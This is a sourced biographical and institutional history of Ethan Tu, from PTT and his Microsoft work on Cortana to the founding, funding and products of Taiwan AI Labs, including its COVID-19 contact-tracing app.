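# Ethan Tu's return from Microsoft and the founding of Taiwan AI Labs

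## Ethan Tu's career before the lab, 1995 to 2016

Ethan Tu (杜奕瑾) is a Taiwanese software engineer who in 2017 founded Taiwan AI Labs, a privately funded research organisation in Taipei. The lab develops artificial intelligence for hospitals, cities and speech, and later began studying coordinated manipulation on social media. Before that, Tu spent about eleven years at Microsoft, working on the search engine Bing and the voice assistant Cortana. Tu was already known in Taiwan for starting PTT, a text-only online forum, with other students at National Taiwan University in 1995.

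### PTT

A bulletin board system (BBS) is an online forum that people use through a terminal that displays only text. Users navigate menus with the keyboard and choose a board on one subject, where they read and reply to posts. Two American hobbyists, Ward Christensen and Randy Suess, built the first BBS in Chicago in 1978. The web later replaced BBSs almost completely in the United States.

Taiwan took another path. In *十五萬人的 BBS是如何煉成的*, a sociology thesis that draws on interviews with the people who built and ran the sites, Li Shao-liang (李, 2012) gives universities the central role. The Ministry of Education opened a publicly funded national academic network in 1992, so students could get online at almost no cost. That same year, National Sun Yat-sen University in Kaohsiung launched a BBS in Chinese, when few other internet services handled the language well. Students then copied the code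 from campus to campus and rewrote it as they went.

李 dates the start of PTT to 14 September 1995, when Tu was a computer science student. The first users were mostly classmates and residents of his building, Men's Dormitory 8. However, the founder of another student site recalled that the dormitories had no network before March 1996. According to National Taiwan University's *Introduction to Dormitory Network*, installation began in the academic year 1995, which ran into the following summer. Either PTT first used some other connection or Tu's building came online before its neighbours. Most accounts call Tu the founder, but he used the more modest "co-founder" with a group of visiting journalists in December 2026, according to La Razón's *Taiwán fabrica el 100 % de los chips avanzados* (2026).

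The university gave PTT little beyond its network connection. Students raised the money for the machines, improved the software and ran the boards without pay. A student club administers the site today, the code is open source, and PTT does no commercial business. 李 argues that the programmers and managers kept working unpaid for years because they were heavy users themselves, who fixed whatever annoyed them and took pride in beating other sites on numbers.

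Official campus sites had much less freedom. The Taiwanese Ministry of Education's 1995 rules for campus boards, *BBS 站管理使用公約*, made each school responsible for supervising its sites and barred users from sending commercial material without the managers' approval, but let the sites decide how to open boards and choose moderators. In 2000 National Taiwan University removed nicknames from its official BBS because some users were arranging sexual encounters through them. The university owned the machines, so it could do this without asking the users. KKCITY, a commercial rival, was outside university control but depended on the market. It stopped expanding after 2003, when the money ran short, and shut down in 2011.

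In 2010 Tu compared PTT and the university to a son and a father, with no chain of command between them. This somewhat overstated PTT's independence. In 2006 and 2007, a plan to take PTT off the academic network had set off a dispute about who owned it. According to 李, the university's computer science department became the nominal owner and PTT stayed on the network. In 2018 Tu returned to the question of control with a plan to decentralise PTT.

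PTT's own counts of simultaneous users rose from 520 in December 1997 to 1,508 in March 1999, 9,485 at the end of 2002, 12,504 in October 2003 and 53,315 in March 2005. On 28 September 2008 the count was 150,158, about the most the system could then carry. A common explanation for the growth is that Taiwan's connections were slow and text loads quickly. 李 doubts that this is enough, since PTT took off just as broadband was spreading, and other text-only sites on the same network declined. Press attention explains more of the later growth. In 2005 a story of infidelity at Tunghai University spread from PTT to the front pages. Reporters then began to search the boards for news, and their coverage brought in new users.

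By then Tu was working in the United States. More than 90% of PTT's 2008 audience arrived after October 2003, so the students who kept it running deserve at least as much credit for its size as Tu, who started it.

The forum also became politically influential. More than 250,000 people joined demonstrations over the death of the conscript Hung Chung-chiu, and New Bloom (2017), an online magazine on Taiwanese politics, traced much of the anger behind them to PTT. During the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when students occupied the legislature to stop a trade agreement with China, PTT had 177,734 people online on the night of 23 March, and about 60% of them were following the protest. Ordinary traffic was around 11 million hits a day. New Bloom wrote that anonymity on PTT made mass discussion easier but also enabled misogyny and allowed crowds to hunt down and harass individuals.

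### The National Institutes of Health and Microsoft

Audrey Tang, a programmer who became Taiwan's digital minister, credits Tu not only with his early work on PTT but also with contributing to the technical infrastructure of Yam, one of the island's first web companies.

From about 2003 to 2006, Tu worked at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *講者介紹*, a page of speaker biographies from Taiwan's public broadcaster, PTS, lists him as head of a programming group at the NIH's human genome institute and mentions cancer detection systems and genetic research. The page doesn't name any specific system or publication, but its outline is credible because speakers usually supply the information for such biographies.

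Tu then moved to Microsoft and stayed until 2017. There is little on record about his years at Bing beyond the fact that he worked there. His work on Cortana is better documented, mostly by Tu himself. In *ChatGPT使用者破億!「生成式AI」是什麼?* (2023), a radio interview transcript from Taiwan FactCheck Center, Tu describes a team responsible for conversation between people and machines. The team worked on Cortana, an assistant that had to be accurate, and on chatbots for casual conversation, where mistakes did less harm. Tu names Tay, an English-language bot that Microsoft put on Twitter, as one of these chatbots.

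Tay learned from what people wrote to one another there and picked up their hatred and racial prejudice. Microsoft withdrew it after about a day. Tu explained the decision partly on legal grounds. He said the team had not settled whether the people who trained the algorithm or the company that released it would be responsible for such remarks, and preferred to take the bot down until the question was resolved.

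Tu also compared this work to ChatGPT. The team trained models on text from the internet, had them generate replies, and used people's reactions to train them further. Tu readily acknowledged that the team's data, models and computing power were tiny by comparison. The interview was about ChatGPT and took place a few months after its release, so hindsight may have made the two seem more alike.

Tu recalled that the slogan in 2016 was that conversation would be the next interface, and that Microsoft announced this at its developer conference. Reporting from the time supports his account of the company's direction. In *Microsoft pitches smart chats with computers*, Bailey (2016) reported from the March conference that the company was promoting Cortana as a way to reach software "bots" that could book a hotel room or order a meal. In 2026 Tu said his job had covered AI research and development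 in more than 44 languages, a figure that La Razón reported on his word.

Sources disagree about what the job was called. They offer four versions:

- **Senior researcher.** Taiwan Today's *Plans for Taiwan AI Labs unveiled* (2017), from a government news site, used this title when the ministry announced the lab. Taiwan Review (2017), a government magazine, repeated it, and TaiwanPlus' *When AI Sings*, from 2025, has the looser "once a Microsoft researcher".
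- **Principal development manager.** This is the title in TU Dortmund's *The Advantages of Taiwan* (2019), the notice for a talk Tu gave in Germany, and on a page from NTNU, a university in Taipei, about Taiwan's response to COVID-19.
- **Research and development director for the Asia-Pacific region.** Taiwan News' *AI is key to shackles of business* (2018) has this version, and Tu used it in the 2023 radio interview. PTS stretches it over all eleven years.
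- **Director of Cortana.** Tang is the source. A transcript on SayIt, an online archive of conversations, has "director of Cortana Technology", and elsewhere Tang said "director of Cortana and speech technology".

None of these comes from Microsoft. "Principal development manager" is the best-supported formal title, because it is specific and appears in career summaries that link the post to Bing, Cortana and the years 2006 to 2017. The Dortmund notice closely follows the wording of the earlier Taiwan Today text, down to "US-based tech giant Microsoft Corp.", but has "principal development manager" instead of "senior researcher". It looks as if somebody copied the sentence and corrected the title. The notice is not fully reliable, though, since it dates the lab to 2016, the year of an early job advertisement.

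The Asia-Pacific title may well also be accurate for Tu's final period at Microsoft. The Chinese text from PTS places the directorship in Microsoft's AI division. In 2016 Microsoft combined the Bing and Cortana teams with its research arm in a new AI group, according to 7wData's *Why Cortana's new boss is obsessed with artificial intelligence*, a reposted interview with the group's head, Harry Shum. If PTS means that group, the title fits only Tu's last months at the company. The merger might also explain why some people remembered him as a researcher and others as a manager of developers. Tang's version is the weakest if it means that Tu had overall charge of Cortana, because the reorganisation gave Shum that role.

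### Reasons for returning

Tu explained the decision to return to Taiwan most directly in a first-person article in 工業技術與資訊 (2019), the monthly magazine of Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute. Tu wrote that by 2015 it had become clear that artificial intelligence would change industries around the world, as the internet had. Tu wanted to bring different ideas into Taiwan and use the technology to transform its economy, and so came back in 2017 to do non-profit research.

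The second part of Tu's argument was that Taiwan had been early and strong in software, online communities and open source, and had many first-rate engineers, but most of them were building their careers elsewhere. Tu pointed to Aja Huang, one of the engineers behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and to Hsu Feng-hsiung, a central figure in IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Tu also cited more than 200 Google employees and more than 300 Microsoft developers, but both groups were in Taiwan. They are examples of foreign companies hiring Taiwanese engineers at home, which is different from emigration, and two famous engineers are not enough to establish where most of the others went. Tang saw Tu's own career as part of the same pattern, and called Tu, with a laugh, "one of the brain drains" in the SayIt transcript.

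Tu gave this explanation two years after the event, when he had a laboratory to promote. The statement closest to the event appeared in Taiwan Today in April 2017. In it, Tu argued that Taiwan combined long experience in computer hardware with fast-growing skill in software, and that the lab could use both to win the island a central place in world AI. This agrees with the later article on ambition and the quality of the engineers. But it does not mention a decision in 2015 or talent lost abroad, and it gives hardware more prominence than it had by 2019. The 2015 date therefore rests on Tu's memory alone, though it is plausible enough for someone then working on Cortana.

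By 2023 Tu had another reason, which Tu called a major one. In the interview published by the Taiwan FactCheck Center, Tu recalled seeing that the data and computing power AI would need could belong to "Big Government", which would use them in the interest of the state, or to "Big Tech", which would use them for profit. Under either, people could lose their privacy and other rights. Tu wanted a third arrangement modeled on PTT, a forum founded to be open and fair when social media elsewhere was being built for profit.

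It is hard to tell how much of this Tu had in mind in 2016. The demand that AI serve people and leave their privacy alone already appears in the 2019 article, so that concern was not new in 2023. But the contrast between governments and technology companies appears in neither the 2019 article nor the 2017 announcement, and it suits the work on shared medical data that the lab had since taken up. The host, Huang Chao-hui, was also not a detached interviewer; she told listeners that she had joined the lab the previous September.

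Tu seems unlikely to have left Microsoft for money. Tang, a sympathetic minister, was sure that he had taken "a huge pay cut" and compared running the lab to running a charity, but the pay cut was a guess, unsupported by salary figures.

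## Recruitment, money and mission in the founding year

The earliest trace of the lab is an English-language job notice on the website of the computer science department at NYCU, a university in Hsinchu. The notice describes the employer only as "a well-funded startup in Taipei", but says its leader created PTT and was about to leave Microsoft, which can only mean Tu. It gives no year, but it lists a talk for candidates on Sunday 4 December, which matches the 2016 calendar. The interview dates, which run into January, match the weekends of that winter, and applications went to a mailbox called TW.AI.2017.

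The company wanted programmers of almost every kind, from people who could write device drivers to specialists in language processing. The list of work included voice and visual interfaces, cloud servers, mobile apps and "defining the experience for next generation social media". It did not mention health care or cities, which became two of the lab's three fields. Candidates had to be good at solving problems, quick to learn and able to apply the data structures and algorithms they had studied at university. Experience with speech, language or face recognition was only "good to have", as was open-source work. Tu seems to have wanted strong general programmers who could pick up AI on the job.

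Pay would depend on experience and would be better than at Taiwan's top companies, though the notice has no figures. The editorial introduction to Tu's 2019 article in 工業技術與資訊 also said that he had recruited software experts at high salaries. The company planned to start work on 16 January in an office near Taipei Main Station. The lab was in that neighbourhood in 2020, according to *Taiwan AI Labs Founder Ethan Tu*, a profile on Taiwan Research Highlight, a site linked to the science ministry.

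The timing also bears on whose idea the lab was. Chen Liang-gee, the science minister who later announced it, did not take office until February 2017, according to AINTU, National Taiwan University's AI research centre. By then Tu had been interviewing engineers for two months and, if the notice was accurate, had money to pay them. Another part of the government may have been involved earlier. Tang joined the cabinet in October 2016 and called the lab "one of the first cases" of the new job, but did not explain what the government did for it.

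### The announcement of 27 April 2017

Tu presented the lab to the press on 27 April 2017 with Chen and Tang, then a minister without portfolio (a cabinet member who heads no ministry). Each had a slightly different idea of the lab.

Chen saw the lab as part of an economic programme. Taiwan Today reported that he expected it to build up AI expertise and innovation-based growth, in step with the state's spending on digital infrastructure. He also told the press conference that 2017 should count as the first year of major AI development in Taiwan, according to Taiwan Today's *Era of artificial intelligence dawns in Taiwan* (2017), an article translated from the magazine Global Views.

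Tang cared more about what other people could do with the lab's work, and hoped that exchanges of data and open-source projects would help universities, non-governmental organisations and smaller companies adopt AI. In *MOST strives to obtain NT$5B budget to construct crucial AI infrastructure*, a Taiwan News report from the event, Lin (2017) similarly described the lab as an open platform where the public could pool data for research and create new user experiences.

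Tu set out the ambition to make Taiwan central to world AI and said the lab was hiring experts in cloud services, mobile applications, and speech and image recognition. The job notice had already listed all of these, so the staffing plan had apparently changed little since December, although next-generation social media no longer appeared in the press reports.

### The founding date

Accounts disagree on when the lab was founded. Lin called this event the lab's launch, while Taiwan Today wrote that the launch would come later in the year. The biography for Tu's 2019 talk at TU Dortmund gives 2016 as the founding year. The job notice suggests January 2017, and most later accounts give either April 2017 or simply 2017.

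April is the best-supported date. Tu gave it in an October 2018 speech reported by Taiwan News, and Chen gave it at a news conference covered by the Taipei Times (2020). It also matches an interview Tu gave in the founding year. *Taiwan Sees Big Potential in Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2017 in the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan's magazine, Taiwan Business TOPICS, says he came home in April to head the new lab.

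However, the lab became public in April, after the work of setting it up had started. If Tu returned only in April, either the engineers started in January without him or the opening was delayed. There is no evidence to show which. The later launch that Taiwan Today expected may have been a formal opening. By July the lab was active enough to attend a cabinet strategy meeting on chips and smart systems, according to *MediaTek's Vice Chairman Shares Views on Development of AI industry* (Lu, 2017).

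The 2016 date may be a mistake, or it may refer to the recruiting and fundraising. None of these accounts includes an official registration, which would show when the lab legally came into existence. Tu was preparing the lab by December 2016 and announced it on 27 April 2017.

### Who paid

Taiwan Today called the lab privately funded and named one backer, MediaTek, a large Hsinchu chip designer that outsources manufacturing. The rest of the money came from unnamed local companies and investors. The report gave no figure for MediaTek's share or the total, so "well-funded" in the job notice is the only description of the lab's starting budget.

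MediaTek had good reason to want a domestic AI industry. Its vice chairman, Hsieh Ching-jiang, spoke for Taiwan's semiconductor association at the July cabinet meeting. According to Lu, he said that AI would drive the island's chip industry forward and that the government should put more resources into it. He expected the market for AI chips to reach US$12.2 billion in 2025. Lu doesn't connect this to the lab, so MediaTek's interest in a domestic AI industry is only a plausible explanation for its investment.

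At the April event, Chen discussed a much larger public budget that is easy to confuse with the private money. The ministry was seeking NT$5 billion, about US$166 million, to build AI servers. Lin quoted Chen as saying that this was a four-year proposal, still under review, and that another NT$1 billion a year would help universities train AI specialists. Taiwan Today reported a single NT$5 billion budget for both the servers and the training. Lin's version is more reliable on this point because it quotes Chen directly and separates the two budgets. Neither report describes any of this money going to the lab.

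Later descriptions gave the state a bigger part in the founding. The lab's own history, on a copy of its About page, says it launched in 2017 "in collaboration with" the ministry. APAC CIOOutlook's *Taiwan AI Labs*, a promotional profile in a trade magazine from July 2019, says the ministry itself launched the lab and describes the NT$5 billion as a five-year plan for an AI platform. The profile is weak evidence against the reports from 2017, which agree that Tu led the project. The better of them on funding is from a government outlet, which had no obvious reason to play down the government's contribution.

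After a visit to Taipei, the American AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *Andrew Visits Taiwan AI Labs*, an undated letter to readers, that the lab had both government and private financing. This need not contradict the announcement, because Ng was describing a lab that already had projects in health care and city traffic, and public bodies may well have begun to pay for some of its work by then. For the founding year, the evidence points to private funding and a good deal of political help.

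### The lab in the government's AI strategy

Chen's ministry called its AI policy "a grand strategy for a small country". The server budget was to come from the Forward-looking Infrastructure Program, an NT$880 billion plan for railways, water, energy and digital networks that the cabinet had presented in March 2017. In August the ministry announced NT$4 billion over four years for the chip industry, with a focus on AI. The cabinet said its whole plan for an AI "innovation ecosystem" would cost NT$16 billion, or about US$529 million, over five years.

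AINTU dates the ministry's four research centres to 1 January 2018. One was at National Taiwan University, and the Taipei Times listed the others at Cheng Kung, Tsing Hua and Chiao Tung universities. The lab therefore came before the main academic part of the strategy. Chen said in 2020 that he would not have had the confidence to promote AI as minister without the support of Tang and Tu. Both were at the news conference where he said this, so he had reason to be generous, but the order of events fits his account.

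Tu told Taiwan Business TOPICS that the government had become more active in supporting AI but was investing less than other countries. The magazine pointed out that South Korea had announced nearly US$850 million in March 2016. Tu also argued that Taiwan could not depend forever on making electronics under contract for foreign brands and needed "a software mindset instead". This was an awkward argument for a lab whose only named investor, MediaTek, was a chip company, although as a designer with no factories, MediaTek also needed programmers.

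### Mission and first fields

The lab's later mission statement begins "Innovate AI in Taiwan and for The World" and promises technology that meets nature and humanity and improves human well-being. It appears in an undated speaker biography published by PTS. The biography mentions an alliance that the lab dates to 2021, so the wording may have been written well after the lab was founded. In a 2019 profile by APAC CIOOutlook, the mission was to "define future experience with Artificial Intelligence for the world". This version's close resemblance to the line about social media in the 2016 job notice suggests that it is nearer to the original.

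In an interview in October 2017, Tu said the lab would work from the bottom up, collecting data and users' experiences, building applications from them and publishing the research. He meant to look for areas of AI that others had neglected. He also wanted to give Taiwan's software engineers a proper outlet at home, so the complaint about lost talent was part of his case for the lab within six months of the announcement.

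In the 2019 article in 工業技術與資訊, Tu explained the choice of neglected areas by writing that the lab started from everyday life in Taiwan and did not have to follow the topics that were popular abroad. He wrote that it should solve the problems of people nearby instead of repeating what everyone else was doing. Tu told Ng much the same, adding that some of the lab's projects were hard to fund commercially and that it published all its work. Ng did not say whether he had checked the claim about publishing.

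By the lab's own account, it set up separate laboratories in 2017 for three fields:

- **Human-machine interfaces**, which covers speech recognition, language and other ways for people to communicate with computers.
- **Health care**, which at first meant mainly software to help doctors interpret medical images and patient data.
- **Smart cities**, which means using cameras and other data to inspect buildings, measure traffic and help run public services.

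Only the first of these follows directly from the job notice, and it is the closest to Tu's work on Cortana. The other two must have taken shape after recruiting began. Taiwan News listed all three in October 2018, but the lab's timeline is the only source for the claim that each had a laboratory in the first year. The team was so small that winter that these "laboratories" were probably project groups.

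Health care was an obvious field for a lab that wanted to use an advantage particular to Taiwan. Tu pointed out that the island had introduced universal health insurance and electronic hospital records early, so it had extensive, high-quality medical data. Machine-learning systems for medical images need many examples labelled by doctors, which makes hospitals with good records valuable partners.

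Getting access to the records was harder. Taiwan Business TOPICS explained that Taiwan's personal data law generally required researchers to get written consent from patients, who had to appear in person. John Eastwood, a lawyer in Taipei, told the magazine that research institutions working on medicine or public health could use an exception if nobody could identify the patients from the data. Many hospitals still hesitated to take the risk. Stephen Su of the Industrial Technology Research Institute wanted looser rules and warned that foreign competitors such as Alibaba were already moving into medical AI. The lab later turned to federated learning, which leaves the records inside each hospital.

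### Staff

Tu told Taiwan Business TOPICS that he had received thousands of résumés soon after the launch, in equal parts from new graduates, Taiwanese returning from overseas and former employees of contract electronics manufacturers. A year later, Taiwan News reported over 1,000 applications since April 2017. It is odd that the later figure is lower, though both could be correct. Taiwan News referred to "Taiwanese applications", which may exclude some people, or Tu may have been speaking loosely, so "more than 1,000" is the safer figure.

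Tu led a team of 30 in January 2018, according to the Taipei Times' *AI could be Taiwan's niche in the world* (2018). If the lab really had received thousands of applications by October 2017, it had hired at most one or two of every hundred applicants. Taiwan Research Highlight put the number of engineers at around a hundred in 2020.

The early engineers are poorly documented. Neither the 2017 interview nor Tu's 2019 article names a colleague at the lab, and the job notice promised candidates a talk with "the leaders" but describes only Tu, so it is unclear who ran the first teams or where they had worked before. The even split Tu described was among applicants, so it doesn't show how many engineers the lab brought back from abroad or hired away from hardware companies.

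In 2019 Tu wrote that the lab's first year had proved that an international-class research team could come together quickly in Taiwan. Ng's letter offers some outside support. Ng met several professors who were spending their sabbaticals at the lab, and they told him that it gave them more engineering help with AI than they could usually find at a university.

Tu also recalled in 2020 that when he left Microsoft, many people warned him that Taiwan's market was too small to support AI development. He replied that Microsoft had since opened a research centre there. By October 2018 Amazon, IBM and Yahoo were also investing in AI research in Taiwan, according to Taiwan News. Tu took this as proof of the quality of local engineers, but it also meant the lab had to compete for them with some of the richest companies in the world.

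## Products, companies and pandemic work, 2018 to 2020

### The Yating transcription app

The lab's work on speech recognition led to Yating Transcript (雅婷逐字稿), an app for the general public that records meetings, lectures and interviews and turns them into text. The Android version came out in November 2018, according to AppGoblin, an app-tracking site. The lab built the app for Mandarin as people speak it in Taiwan, with the local accent and English words mixed into sentences. It can also mark who is speaking and produce subtitle files for videos.

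In his April 2019 article in 工業技術與資訊, Tu wrote that Yating overtook Gmail and other popular apps in its first week to become the most downloaded app on Google Play. He presumably meant the Taiwanese chart, and such a ranking reflects only a short burst of downloads. AppGoblin estimates that people installed the Android app about 295,000 times over the next seven years and that about 13,300 people use it each month. These figures, which exclude the web version, suggest that Yating is a useful specialist tool with a loyal following, but less popular than the comparison with Gmail implies.

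The lab added a caption mode after noticing that deaf and hard-of-hearing people needed one. It shows speech as text in real time, so users can follow classes, television programmes and conversations with people whose masks prevent lip-reading. Tu said it greatly helped deaf users, but he gave no figures for the number of users or the captions' accuracy. APAC CIOOutlook claimed in a promotional profile that Yating stood out from the Chinese speech engines of iFlytek and Baidu, but it included no test results to support this.

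The lab promised not to sell users' recordings to advertisers and offered customised versions to companies and government departments. The Judicial Yuan, which administers Taiwan's courts, later became a customer. According to Taiwan AI Labs, a speech-recognition system for court proceedings dates from 2023.

### Hospital projects

The best-documented medical product is DeepMets, which finds brain tumours in MRI scans. Tu told Tsai and Hwang that the lab developed it with Taipei Veterans General Hospital from more than 8,000 brain images (*Taiwan AI Labs gives priority to medical care*, December 2019). By then the hospital was using DeepMets with patients and sending the lab corrections to improve it.

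Guo Wan-You, a director at the hospital, told APAC CIOOutlook that reading these images used to take a doctor 10 minutes and now took about 20 seconds. Guo also said there was "little to no margin of error", a stronger claim than the profile's own statement that the software was almost as accurate as human labelling. Guo was a partner in the project, and the time saving doesn't show whether doctors caught more tumours or treated patients better. Taiwan approved the software as a medical device in September 2022, nearly three years after Tu reported clinical use, and Vietnam approved it in 2023. It is not clear under what rules the hospital used the software before the Taiwanese approval.

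A second system monitors patients for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. It collects blood test results and vital signs from hospital equipment, estimates the patient's risk and alerts doctors. Ray Jade Chen, the head of Taipei Medical University Hospital, said the hospital had introduced it in intensive care the year before, which would be 2018. Tu's article places the project in the emergency department, so the system may have served both. Neither account gives its false alarm rate, which matters because busy staff must decide whether to trust the alerts.

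Taiwan eradicated malaria in 1965 but still has 10 to 30 cases a year among people arriving from abroad. Hospitals send blood smears from suspected cases to Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (CDC), where an expert looks for parasites under a microscope. By 2019 the CDC's only top-ranked expert, Guo Mingzhu, was close to retirement. Taiwan AI Labs worked with Guo's team on an algorithm to detect the parasites, and planned to publish it with the labelled images so that hospitals anywhere could use them for free.

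A Taiwan CDC programme report covering 2021 gives independent support for the need to read malaria smears automatically. It lists this among its aims, as a way to speed up diagnosis and make up for a shortage of experts. The report does not name the lab or describe a finished system.

The lab also built software for National Taiwan University Hospital to screen and label medical images, and worked on genetics with the hospital, the National Health Research Institutes and Taiwan Biobank. One of its genetic tools, variant2literature, lets scientists search the full text of more than two million documents for a mutation. Sequencing one person's genome identifies millions of variants, so finding the relevant research by hand is slow.

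### The Tainan survey and PTT.ai

For its smart-city work, the lab photographed all of Tainan's Anping district from a drone with 360-degree cameras. Authorised users could move around the images and choose their own view. In his article, Tu describes the result as a database for inspecting bridges and buildings, made in the spirit of Chi Po-lin, who filmed Taiwan from the air. Tu also described other uses to APAC CIOOutlook, such as counting vehicles, finding free parking spaces and estimating crop losses after a disaster, but these seem to have been only possibilities at that stage. Neither account mentions the city repairing a bridge or building because of the survey.

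In 2018 Tu also returned to his oldest project, PTT. The lab and BiiLabs, a Taiwanese distributed-ledger company, announced PTT.ai, a plan to rebuild PTT so that it no longer depended on servers in one place. A distributed ledger, such as a blockchain, is a record that many computers hold and update together. The cryptocurrency news site BlockTempo, drawing on BiiLabs' press release, listed three parts of the plan: the ledger, an identity system called TangleID that would let users control their own accounts and personal data, and a distributed file store called TangleMedia.

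Under the plan, the lab was also expected to replace PTT's existing points system with a new PTT coin. Writers could charge coins for a post or sell subscriptions, and the system would keep a small share of each transaction for upkeep. The partners argued that this would free the forum from advertising and outside interests. It would also have put a price on reading in a forum that had grown on free posts and volunteer labour. The press release also listed more than ten million users, apparently a count of visits rather than people.

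BiiLabs said that the new system would open gradually after experiments and stress tests, but there is no record that it opened. PTT is still a conventional bulletin board, so the plan appears to have gone no further than the announcement.

### The companies

According to the lab's own history, it set up five companies in 2018: Yating Smart for speech, Zhuoyan for smart cities and transport, Taiwan Medical Imaging for hospitals, Taiwan Genomics for precision medicine, and Taiwan AI Engine for computing services. The companies closely match the lab's research fields. The lab has not explained why it created them, but the most likely reason is that a company could sign contracts with hospitals and customers, seek approval for a medical device and take investment while the lab continued its research.

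Ownership is harder to establish. An APAC CIOOutlook news item about the Vietnamese approval of DeepMets calls the imaging company, TAIMedimg, a "subsidiary", which would normally mean that the lab or its owner controlled it. In a November 2025 announcement of a training course, Taiwan AI Labs (2025) instead used the term "strategic partner" for YaTing Intelligence, which is probably another translation of Yating Smart, and named Cheen Liao as the company's chairman. A 2026 version of the lab's history also calls TAIMedimg a "strategic partner" and omits the list of five companies.

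"Strategic partner" could describe a company in which the lab still holds shares, or one that it has sold or never owned. None of these pages names a shareholder. In practice the businesses remain closely entangled:

- **Medical imaging.** When lab researchers published a paper on COVID-19 in 2020, the lab's contact address was at TAIMedimg's internet domain. The lab's healthcare page still presents TAIMedimg's products under the heading "Our Story".
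- **Speech and language.** The 2026 history says that Yating Intelligence develops FedGPT, the language model product for organisations that want to keep their data in-house. The 2025 announcements credit the same product to the lab, whose own instructors teach the course on it. AppGoblin lists the lab as the developer of the Yating app.

This suggests shared staff, or at least people working for more than one of the organisations. The companies may pay the lab for research, or the lab may have paid to get them started, but no published accounts show which. Yating and TAIMedimg are evidently active. Zhuoyan, Taiwan Genomics and Taiwan AI Engine do not appear in the 2026 history, and their current status is unknown.

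### Nonprofit status and later funding

The lab calls itself the first nonprofit AI research organisation in Asia. The Chinese biography of Tu published by PTS repeats this, but the English text on the same page reads "Asia's first open AI research organization". That is a different claim, since a lab can publish its code and still make a profit.

The case for calling the lab a nonprofit rests mainly on its behavior. Tu wrote in 2019 that he wanted to do AI research in a nonprofit way, and projects such as malaria detection had little commercial value. The lab also released some of its software for anyone to use. Ng accepted the description and compared the lab to OpenAI, which also started as a nonprofit. The comparison fits better than Ng may have intended, because OpenAI later developed its products through a for-profit company.

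However, the legal evidence suggests that the lab is a company. On Apple's App Store, the listing for a quarantine app that the lab made in 2020 gives company names for both the seller, "AI Labs, LLC", and the copyright holder, "AILabs.tw Inc". The lab had called itself a startup in its first job notice, and the 2017 announcement mentioned investors, who usually expect a return. By 2025 the lab also had a general manager for "industry solutions" and was marketing FedGPT to banks and hospitals.

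PTS's biography of Tu says he also chairs a foundation for AI development in Taiwan (臺灣人工智慧發展基金會), but doesn't explain its connection to the lab. The foundation might own the lab, finance it or be separate from it. An entry in the company or foundation register would show the lab's legal form, but none of the published accounts cites one. The App Store names don't disprove the nonprofit claim, because a company can put all its income back into research. It is fair to describe the lab as having nonprofit aims, though its legal status as a nonprofit remains unproven.

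The claim to be "first in Asia" is weaker still, because universities and public institutes are also nonprofit, and many in Asia were studying AI long before 2017. One of the lab's researchers, Tyng-Luh Liu, also belonged to the information science institute of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. The claim can be true only of independent institutes devoted entirely to AI, and the lab has not published a comparison with others of that kind.

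Sources disagree about the lab's later funding. Ng mentioned public money, and APAC CIOOutlook called the lab "government supported". But according to the English description of the Yating app, all of that product's funding came from Taiwanese "non-governmental organizations". The description reads like a translation, and the phrase may simply mean the private sector. Both accounts could be true if public money went to other projects.

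If the state did fund the lab, it probably did so project by project. *AI sets sails, propelling the Ministry of Science and Technology* (2020), from the national supercomputing centre (NCHC), describes the ministry's March 2020 review of three years of its AI strategy. The review lists five programmes, covering cloud computing, university research centres, chips, robotics and a public competition, and the lab is not one of them. However, the lab's partners included public hospitals, the CDC and city governments. The value of any contracts with them is not public, so the size of the government's share is unknown.

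### X-rays, drugs and quarantine

When COVID-19 reached Taiwan in early 2020, the lab already had genetics and imaging platforms that it could adapt. It began using them to study the virus in February, according to Taiwan Research Highlight. Researchers compared the genomes of virus samples to see how closely they were related, and combined this with case investigations to work out how the infection had spread.

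The lab also used an algorithm to screen more than 2,000 existing medicines for possible treatments. It picked out remdesivir, an antiviral that others were already testing in patients. This was a reasonable check on the method, but it gave doctors no new treatment. The profile calls the drug "the first potential cure", which makes the result sound like a discovery.

Tu said in 2020 that the lab was developing software to look for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays uploaded to the national health insurance system, to help doctors judge a patient's risk early. According to the lab's history, its pneumonia detection system then became the "world's first" to receive emergency authorisation from Taiwan's Food and Drug Administration. Only Taiwan's regulator gives that authorisation, so this amounts to first in Taiwan. The history gives no figures for how many patients the system screened or how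 many cases it missed.

The lab worked with the cabinet and the CDC on Health Report (健康回報), an app for people in quarantine that was listed in the App Store. It combined the entry form for travellers with daily health reports, and used face recognition, voice recognition and satellite positioning. It could track the phone's location even when the app was closed. The lab took nearly the opposite approach in its other pandemic app, which was meant for everyone.

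### The social distancing app

In April 2020 Chien Hung-wei, the head of the cabinet's cyber security department, said that Taiwan was working on an app to help people keep their distance, according to Focus Taiwan. The aim was to warn people who had been near an infected person without giving the government a map of everyone's contacts. Ho, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Social Distancing 2.0 with Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing to Avoid a Second Wave*, set out the design. The team came from the lab, including Tu, and from National Taiwan University. The app worked as follows:

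1. Each phone generates a random identifier and broadcasts it over Bluetooth. It switches to a new one every 15 minutes, so that nobody can follow the phone for long.
2. Other phones with the app store a scrambled copy of the identifier, the time and the strength of the signal, which gives a rough idea of distance. This record stays on the phone for 28 days.
3. A user who tests positive can upload the identifiers that their own phone has broadcast. They need a code from the health authorities, which prevents false reports.
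4. Every four hours, each phone downloads the list of infected users' identifiers and compares it with its own record. If it finds a match, it estimates the risk from distance and time, and warns its owner when the risk is high.

The comparison happens on the phone, so the server never receives information about who met whom. The server deletes the uploaded identifiers after seven days. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could record identifiers and rebroadcast them elsewhere to cause false alarms, and that infected users could refuse to upload.

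In the paper, the team also modelled an epidemic in which each infected person would infect six others if nobody took precautions. Isolating people within a day of their first symptoms reduced that number to 2.18. Contact tracing by app could not bring it below one, where an epidemic starts to shrink, even if 90% of people took part. If the app also warned users when they stood too close to each other, 50% participation was enough.

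That second result depends on generous assumptions. The model multiplies transmission by 1 − *fp*, where *f* is the share of people with the app and *p* is the protection from staying six feet apart. This treats every user as protected in every encounter, but the warning works only when both people have the app, which at 50% adoption covers about a quarter of random meetings. The warning also appears only after 15 minutes at close range, and the model has no separate term for users who ignore it.

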